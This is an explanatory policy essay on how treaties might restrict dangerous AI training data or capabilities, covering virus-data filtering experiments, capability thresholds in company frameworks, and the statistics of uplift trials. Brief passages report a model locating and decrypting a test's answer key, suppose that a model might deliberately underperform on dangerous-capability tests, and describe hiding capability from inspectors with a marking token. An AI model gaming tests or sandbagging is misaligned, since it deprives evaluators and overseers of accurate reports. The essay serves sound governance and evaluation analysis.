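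In one test, the models ranked altered versions of a protein by how well they would work, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Between the smallest and largest models, the average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on the full data, but by only about a third as much, 0.071, for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two increases were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

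A narrow exclusion produced more than half of the average loss in predictive ability that a broad one did, which is encouraging for drafters who want to leave most virus data alone. For models with 650 million weights, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11 percent of the database. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8 percent, but worsened the models' predictions of viral sequences by only about 1.6 times as much.

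However, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the average loss, and the ranking scores for some other families hardly changed. The researchers also trained each model only once, and they measured predictions about proteins rather than anyone's ability to cause harm.

As with Evo 2, training on the removed data restored the ability, in this case almost completely and with modest resources. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. This supports the levels, since a person who cannot get the data cannot use it to restore the ability. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, and a rule limited to new data would leave it public.

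### Whether the ability stays close to the data

Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels assume that data gives a model abilities closely related to the data's content. If so, a model needs sequences from human viruses to write realistic ones, and functional data to predict how a virus will behave. They also give evidence against the need for functional data, since several models predict how well viruses will function from sequences alone. They write that the framework "would require revision" if models can generalise well enough from large volumes of a limited kind of data, such as sequences.

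They do not describe the revised framework, but it would probably have to move sequence data up from BDL-1, which would extend the restrictions to much more of ordinary virology. The proposal is narrow only because it treats functional data as the scarce ingredient.

Maiwald and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on the first part of the assumption. When they removed only some virus families, the loss stayed largely within those families. This suggests the models had learned little about either the removed or the remaining families from the other group, which is the separation a data-type clause needs.

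They also gave the largest filtered model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed. Its ranking score on viral proteins rose enough to close 63 percent of the original gap on one set of tests and 33 percent on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Still, a developer who followed the exclusion exactly could recover a good part of the missing ability from permitted material. In the terms used earlier, some of the viral results were partly derivable, and a better model might derive more of them.

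The data may not stay scarce either. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that automated laboratories, including ones researchers rent and operate remotely, can do a growing share of the work of producing data. If a table of measurements becomes cheap to reproduce, forbidding the published copy achieves less.

### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, is much more sceptical. Its chapter on data states that "risky data are hard to define". It is difficult to tell which features of the training data cause a neural network to make a given prediction. The report therefore considers it infeasible to identify in advance data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, say, greater virulence, while leaving it able to predict that a vaccine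 built from a harmless virus is safe. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data. The report expects this to hinder research and calls it impractical because the most competitive models use all the data they can get.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bloomfield and colleagues name whole kinds of data, so they don't need to know what a model learned from each row of a table. Maiwald and colleagues then removed a large amount of data, and the models' performance on non-viral proteins barely suffered. On this evidence, the National Academies overestimated how much removing data would damage the rest of biology.

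But the vaccine example still applies, because Maiwald and colleagues counted every loss of performance on viral proteins as a success, while a vaccine designer would count many of the same losses as harm. The experiment did not separate useful predictions about a virus from dangerous ones, a distinction the National Academies doubted anyone could draw. The review *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts also question whether excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous abilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

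The National Academies think people can recognise some datasets worth worrying about. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, their report recommends monitoring for new datasets that could pose risks. It also says that no available tool could design a completely new virus and that no dataset suitable for training such a tool was known to exist. That finding quickly became dated. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the presenter describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not humans.

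### Outbreaks

The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for preventing and responding to epidemics, and restrictions could do the most harm when a new disease appears. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that policymakers should lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post otherwise favorable to the proposal, tests this reply against the events of 2020. A researcher published the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The post concludes that the exception has to work quickly, without waiting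 for a committee.

An exception for the new pathogen might also be too narrow. Pannu says in the interview that the vaccine designers knew which protein to target because of years of research on an earlier, related virus. If the levels had covered that research, an exception for only the new virus would have left some of the most useful data restricted. Approved researchers could still have used it, but many of the people involved in the work in early 2020 had no reason to seek approval beforehand.

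The outbreak objection is much weaker against a clause that restricts only training. Scientists could still publish and read everything, and a user could paste a new genome into a prompt the day it was published. The clause would hinder research that needs a newly trained model. Drafters could reduce that harm with an automatic exception that begins when a government reports human cases to the WHO and also covers related pathogens.

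### General-purpose models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from specialised models that read proteins or DNA. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern. A clause that covers only general-purpose models, like the specimen clause above, would therefore miss the models the levels were designed for. The drafters would have to extend it to specialised biological models, some of which are so small that they fall far below the computing thresholds in the draft treaties.

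Extending the clause to general-purpose models would have few drawbacks. Few people need a chatbot trained on millions of rows of laboratory readings, and a developer can leave out a database more easily than it can find every sentence about a topic. But the benefit would probably be small too, because text contains conclusions as well as measurements. One sentence in a review article could state which change to the enzyme works best in cold water. A model trained on that sentence has the most valuable result in the table, but the sentence counts as only one measurement under the data-type clause, so a topic clause and its filter are needed to catch it.

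A general-purpose model can also obtain the data after training. The podcast's host recounts a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, found the test's full dataset online and worked out how to decrypt the answers. Such a model could presumably download a public table of measurements, or run a specialised model trained on one. Controlling access to the data would help here, but restricting the general-purpose model's training data would not.

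### Chemistry and code

In chemistry, a data-type clause could name toxicity measurements, such as those used to build the drug-discovery software that proposed toxic molecules. Drug companies need the same data, so drafters might restrict only measurements on families of molecules with no medical or industrial use, which would spare most drug research. The clause would still miss much of what the states fear, especially if it covered only new data, because the best-known chemical weapons are decades old and their toxicity is publicly known.

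This approach works worst for code. The National Academies explain that AI models for biology depend on data because the underlying rules are mostly unknown, whereas a model can improve at chess or Go without more data because the rules are fully known. Programming is closer to chess, since a model can test its own programs and easily produce new training data with each attempt. If a clause forbade training on records of past attacks, a developer could have a model practise on deliberately flawed test programs and collect the results. Extending the clause to those results would help only if the skill depended on them, but Claude Mythos Preview reportedly became good at finding flaws through general training in coding and reasoning, using ordinary code.

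## Naming forbidden capabilities

Under a capability clause, inspectors would test the finished model, so the clause would cover a skill like Mythos Preview's whether the model had read a forbidden conclusion, worked it out during training or deduced it while answering a question.

The sample capability clause still needs a lot of work, though. It forbids a model that can "substantially help" an untrained person produce a weapon, and a good encyclopedia arguably already provides some of that help.

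### The parts of a complete definition

This is a more complete version for the harmless enzyme:

> *Completed capability clause:* No Party shall train, or let anyone in its jurisdiction train, a general-purpose model that would raise the share of first-year biology students who develop a washing-powder enzyme for cold water within six months by at least 20 percentage points, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers may switch off the model's refusals, connect it to the internet and fine-tune it for up to a week. A model is in breach if inspectors judge that it more likely than not meets this description.

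The clause specifies a task, the person being helped, a baseline without the model, the tools and effort allowed, a threshold, and the confidence required. Changing any of these can change whether the same model is judged to have the forbidden capability.

The description has to name a complete task, because "help with enzyme research" would cover even a model that only corrected the spelling in students' reports. The choice of person matters because a beginner may gain a great deal from clear explanations that a specialist doesn't need.

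The comparison measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other means they have. Suppose 10 of every 100 students succeed with 2021 tools, and four successive models raise that number to 20, 30, 40 and 50. The second model reaches the limit when compared with the 2021 tools. If the clause instead compared each model with the one before it, all four would be lawful, even though students would be five times as likely to succeed with the fourth model as with the 2021 tools.

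*Elicitation* is a tester's effort to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools or further training. Without a rule on elicitation, a developer could test a model that refuses every question about enzymes and report that the model helps nobody.

A threshold can be a difference, as here, or a ratio. A model that raised success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would breach a ban on doubling, even though it had helped only one more student in a thousand. Ratios can also be ambiguous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026 after readers pointed out unclear wording. If a measure of AI development is normally multiplied by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81, as two normal years would, but a reader could easily have thought it meant multiplying by 18.

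In close cases, whether a model is in breach depends on how confident inspectors must be. If they estimate 22 extra successes but think the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 32, the model is in breach under a "more likely than not" standard but lawful under one that requires near certainty.

### What existing texts specify

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what it could do. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, reproduces the definition in a report on open models.

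The definition covered a model even if it had safeguards, or if it would perform this well only after an easy modification. Paul Scharre wrote for the think tank CNAS (2023) that users can easily train safeguards away and modifying a model often costs only a few hundred dollars. But the size condition left out small specialised models, such as the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained.

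President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model" without defining it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Instead, it tells agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers can't check their models against a secret test, although this matters less while the scheme is voluntary.

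The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) describes the dangers and leaves developers to set their own measurable tiers of capability. It includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase their potential impact, so it covers help to experts as well as beginners. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same formula for cyberattacks.

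California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving expert-level help with creating a weapon. The law excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion treats derived knowledge differently from its premises. If Swanson's idea about fish oil had been dangerous in 1985, the exclusion would have covered a model that repeated the four published findings, but not one that stated the unpublished conclusion.

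The companies' own thresholds are more detailed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat. This assistance is measured against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

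Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold covers significant help in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage, when given to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are few, perhaps hundreds worldwide.

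All these texts name a task. The table shows how they treat the other five parts. "Open" means that the definition's wording does not settle the point.

| Text | Person helped | Comparison | Tools and effort | Threshold | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Non-experts | Open | Easy modifications count; safeguards don't | "Substantially" lower barrier | Open |
| EU code | Malicious actors | Open | State-of-the-art testing | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
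| SB 53 | Anyone | Excludes information public elsewhere | Open | Expert-level help, and more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Best settings and tools, almost no refusals | "Meaningful" help | Holistic judgment |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Open | Open | "Significant" help | Open |
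| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Open | Replaces a leading specialist | Open |

None of these texts quantifies uplift. SB 53 instead measures harm in casualties and dollars, which look precise but describe an event that has not happened. A draft US bill from Anthropic has the same weakness. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model posing a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall below the draft's $1 billion limit. Nobody can forecast the cost of a future cyberattack accurately enough to tell those figures apart.

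The companies also leave themselves much discretion in their definitions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific terms, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This discretion is reasonable when a company sets safeguards for its own products, but in a treaty it would let each state choose tests that its developers pass.

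Companies can also reword a definition at any time. CB-2 once referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced this with the wording about specialists and called the change a clarification. On a plain reading, the new version is narrower, because a model can give a team a lot of help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

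### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a high-level goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI gave this designation. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

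For those 25 days, Astra's status under a treaty would have depended on how much confidence the treaty required. A ban on any model whose developer could not rule out the capability would have applied on 7 August, while a ban that required a positive finding would have applied only in September. Anthropic has faced the same uncertainty in biology and chemistry. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely" crossed CB-1.

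OpenAI's paraphrases of its own levels create a further difficulty. The September announcement describes a model that works without a person guiding each step, but the framework requires one that works without human intervention. A model whose operator had to step in twice a day would meet only the announcement's description.

The company has also paraphrased its High level for cybersecurity. To reach that level under the framework, a model must remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and the framework's examples all involve automation. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI included models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is help a model might give without automating anything. Such differences do little harm in a company's announcements, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would argue for whichever definition its model did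 not meet.

### Learning of a breach too late

OpenAI had to test Astra to discover its level. Under a capability clause, every developer would have to test its models to learn theirs, even if it had used only permitted material and followed every filtering rule.

A developer who found the breach would still not know how to correct it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites earlier findings that capabilities are hard to define, link to particular data, or remove without side effects. If a model can develop the enzyme because it has learned protein chemistry, statistics and laboratory planning, the capability does not come from any single document. The developer might have to guess what to remove and then repeat months of training.

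Drafters could reduce the waste by requiring periodic tests during training. OpenAI's framework already provides for testing a partly trained model if the company forecasts that it could pose a severe risk before release. A developer that tested weekly would lose at most a week of training after the model gained a forbidden capability, provided the tests were quick and good enough to detect it.

But a model can also exceed the limit after training ends, without any change to its weights. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capabilities, because people keep finding better prompts and building better software around models. Suppose a model helps 15 more students per 100 succeed when its developer tests it, and someone then publishes a planning program that raises this to 25. If the completed clause counted such programs among the permitted tools, the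 model would become unlawful because of someone else's work. A fairer clause would count only the tools available on the day of testing, but it would also permit a model that later became as useful as a forbidden one.

Developers might be unable to design a test for nuclear weapons capabilities. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for nuclear weapons, and says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Under a capability clause, governments would have to test models for nuclear knowledge themselves or share secrets with private companies. Companies outside the nuclear states might get neither kind of help.

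### A ceiling on competence

A capability clause covers derived knowledge because it applies however a model gains the capability, including through general intelligence. A ban on one skill can therefore limit a model's ability in a whole subject. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together, and Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to coding and reasoning. If a developer could keep its next model below a cyber threshold only by making it worse at programming, the states would effectively have banned models with greater programming ability.

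The enzyme developer might likewise have to weaken the model's explanations of protein chemistry until fewer students succeeded, which would also harm students working on medicines.

The severity of this problem depends on whether developers can separate the dangerous skill from the rest. Filtering experiments by Rathi and Radford and by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they can in medicine and biology, so the ceiling would probably be high in those fields, at least while the dangerous tasks depend on measured facts. In programming, models can practise and check their own work, so a ban is likely to conflict much more with ordinary usefulness.

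In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI has since called for deliberate limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, to keep AI under human control. It would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of text prediction that it calls its closest approximation of "model IQ". Such limits would not single out weapons knowledge.

Perplexity is a particularly weak measure for derivable knowledge. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Writing out their steps let models combine the separate facts about invented couples, so a limit on perplexity alone could permit a model that had become much better at deriving forbidden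 conclusions.

### Whether danger belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole approach in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. In one of their examples, the same persuasive email can serve as marketing or as part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link leads, and a model that only writes the text has access to neither piece of information. They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in email services' filters.

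Wybitul similarly argues that, in science, the same question about how antibodies recognise a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who has split a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions. Testing the answers cannot distinguish the two people. He recommends that companies check users' credentials before releasing answers in high-risk subjects.

This is a good objection to the short specimen clause, which treats "can help produce a weapon" as a fact about the model alone. The completed clause partly addresses it by also describing a person, a year and a set of tools. Whether a model meets that clause can change when those change. For example, a model that exploits flaws in well-protected software becomes less dangerous once the owners repair the flaws.

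Capabilities still matter, because nobody can use a model to find a flaw that it can't find in any setting. So a capability threshold can show where to look for danger, though not how much there is. Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain capability level triggers stricter safeguards. Executive Order 14110 likewise required reporting for dual-use foundation models but did not ban them. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra's release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its framework.

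A trigger can tolerate vaguer wording than a ban, because a developer wrongly caught by it has to take extra precautions rather than give up a whole model. A trigger also lets the rule account for the setting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether anyone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Anthropic's draft bill follows that reasoning. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said a court could block a model with dangerous capabilities *and* insufficient safeguards, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

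Competition can weaken such duties. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A treaty that imposed the same duties on every developer would remove much of the reason for this exception.

But safeguards work only while someone who wants them controls the model. If a developer publishes the weights, or a government runs the model for its own weapons programme, the user can remove the refusals and ignore the credential checks. Executive Order 14110 disregarded safeguards for this reason. A ban based on capability is easier to justify for such models. States that preferred a trigger would have to restrict who may hold the weights and accept that some models have the prohibited knowledge.

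## What it takes to measure a forbidden capability

A state that accused another of breaking a capability clause would need a test result. The completed clause for the harmless enzyme forbids a model that raises first-year students' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. To apply it, a tester has to choose a task, set up a comparison group, get the best performance out of the model, count the successes and estimate how far off the count could be.

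### A task that is safe to set

A tester can ask students to develop a real enzyme but not a real weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus but use only harmless materials. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They did not have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even finishing all five tasks took less than a real project would.

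A proxy benchmark is much cheaper, but a model can score well on one without the knowledge the benchmark is supposed to measure. On WMDP-Bio, for example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options without the questions, each model got at least half right. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had been guessing independently.

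If an agreement set a limit of 45 percent on this benchmark, a one-line program that picks the longest answer would exceed it, even though the program contains no information about biology. The model trained with the strong filter, which scored 40 percent on the full set, would be within the limit.

Better questions would remove these shortcuts, but a test on a screen can still differ from laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. Its benchmark has 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. A model might correctly read a clean published graph of the enzyme's performance but misread a student's blurred photograph of a failed culture.

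### The comparison group

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers blocked AI tools on the first group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

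A clause that compares a model with the tools of 2021 would become harder to test every year. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, which the comparison group could still read if the tester blocked only chatbots. The tester would need something close to an archived copy of the 2021 internet and participants who had not already learned biology from a chatbot.

The tester also has to decide who counts as a novice. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a minimum and a maximum. For biology, a participant must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject.

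The framework, from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also separates two kinds of help. One group of participants writes a plan without a model and revises it with a model on the second day. Another group only plans without a model, and a third has the model from the start. The third group's plans show how much the model helps people who begin with nothing, and the first group's revisions show how much it improves an existing plan. A model might be poor at designing an enzyme project but very good at finding the mistake in one that is failing, so drafters who forbid "help" should say which kind they mean.

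### Getting the best out of the model

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with more skill, time or money might succeed where the tester failed.

People in trials often use the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, although some of the work involved judging how cells looked. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions and solved programming problems with help from several models. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

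Tests can also miss a capability because the testers ask poor questions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria (uncertainty range 34 to 48 percent). The researchers, who work at the company Gamow Labs, report that one-sentence hints showed the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to use. Testers who give hints have to avoid giving away the answer, but a user with some expertise would supply similar hints without thinking about it.

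Safeguards can hide a capability as well. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. The AISI trial measures what people can do with the product as sold, but a clause that covers a capability regardless of safeguards needs tests like Hong and colleagues'.

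Testers can learn more about what a model can do by training it further. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models easily regained their ability with viral proteins when fine-tuned, which a tester who had not tried fine-tuning would have missed.

A model may also recognise a test and perform worse on purpose. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests, so a capable model may be able to tell them apart. If it learned during training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions, it could have a reason to fail.

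A developer could also hide a capability deliberately. Lee, Han and Yun's marking method would work for this, though it was designed as a safeguard. An inspector who didn't know about the special token would have recorded a score of 18 percent on WMDP-Bio for a model that had scored 79 percent before the marking.

### One network, two results

AISI built a simulated company network to test whether a model can carry out a long attack without help. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

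The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer *checkpoint* (a later saved version of the same model) finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. An inspector who had certified in April that Mythos Preview could not complete the second network would have been wrong by May about a model with the same name.

On its own, the change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of a real improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37 percent of the time. The second simulation is better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

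The tester's budget also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more it spent on tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one full attempt would cost $1,000. A developer who wanted a low score could set a lower token limit.

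On its separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time, and says that this cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. The capped results are good for measuring a trend, but a treaty based on whether a model *can* do something would need uncapped results.

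These simulations are also easier than real attacks because they have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms. So the results give a lower bound on what the model can do in the simulation, but they may overstate what it could do to a well-defended company. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI also point out that the release of GPT-5.5, which had similar scores, did not cause a catastrophe.

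### Counting successes in the laboratory

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models cutting people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

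When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

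The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement is about 86 percent. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other measures point the same way. Among participants with access to AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it. Participants with AI also made more progress at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

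So the trial does not establish whether these models helped, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these users and these models. At the top of the first interval, the comparison group's 6.6 percent would be multiplied by 2.62 to give about 17 percent, an increase of less than 11 percentage points. If the trial had been a test under the enzyme clause, the models would probably have passed, because the clause sets a threshold of 20 points, but the result would have been inconclusive if the clause had forbidden a doubling instead.

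That difference lets a state cheat easily by choosing a very hard task. When almost nobody can finish the task, both groups score near zero and no model can show a large uplift in percentage points. In the cyber trial, nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, novices did 18 percentage points better with AI, and participants with a technical background did 5 points better. An agreement would have to specify a task of moderate difficulty rather than let the state being tested choose.

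### Why the novices failed

One likely reason for the low success rates is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and found that bad advice also contributed.

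One of the three central tasks began with choosing materials and a method on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with access to AI models had requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested a serious lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so as many as 41 percent of those who reached the practical stage with a workable plan succeeded.

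The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than this figure implies. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If they are right, a repeat of the trial might find considerably more uplift, and a government still using the original result would be relying on model errors that developers have since fixed.

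On computer tasks, the benefit was already clear with models from 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured finished laboratory work, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, an inspector who used only the computer tasks would be far more worried than one who used only the laboratory.

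### How many people a test needs

A tester can calculate in advance how many participants a trial needs. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the bracket is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 430 people per group.

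| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The fourth row corresponds to an uplift of 1.4 times, close to the estimate from the laboratory trial. Confirming an effect of that size on a task that 5 percent of people can finish would take about 4,400 participants.

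The table only covers whether there is any uplift. Deciding whether uplift is above a threshold is harder when the true value is close to the threshold. Suppose 10 percent of students develop the enzyme without the model and 35 percent with it. The uplift is 25 points, so the model breaches the clause's 20-point threshold. But showing that the uplift is above 20 points, and not just above zero, takes about 1,000 students per group.

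A result of zero successes is also easy to misread. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 3 percent, because at that rate a run of 100 failures happens about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3/n. A tester who wanted to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

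Low success rates matter most for software, where someone can run a model repeatedly. A model that succeeds at an attack 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test. A user who made 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, as long as the failures didn't alert anyone. In a laboratory, each attempt takes days and uses up materials, so the same 1 percent rate is less alarming.

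### Who pays, and how often

The participants in the laboratory trial spent about 22,600 hours on it. A trial with 430 people per group and the same schedule would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, paying them alone would cost about $4 million.

Companies, foundations and governments have so far shared these costs. The laboratory trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advised on the design but had no authority over it. The British government has put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Companies should probably pay, since they create the need for the tests, but a developer that hires its own tester can choose a lenient one. Under a treaty, developers could pay into a common fund and the agency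 could choose the testers. Universities would need a lower fee, or the cost of testing would end their research on large models.

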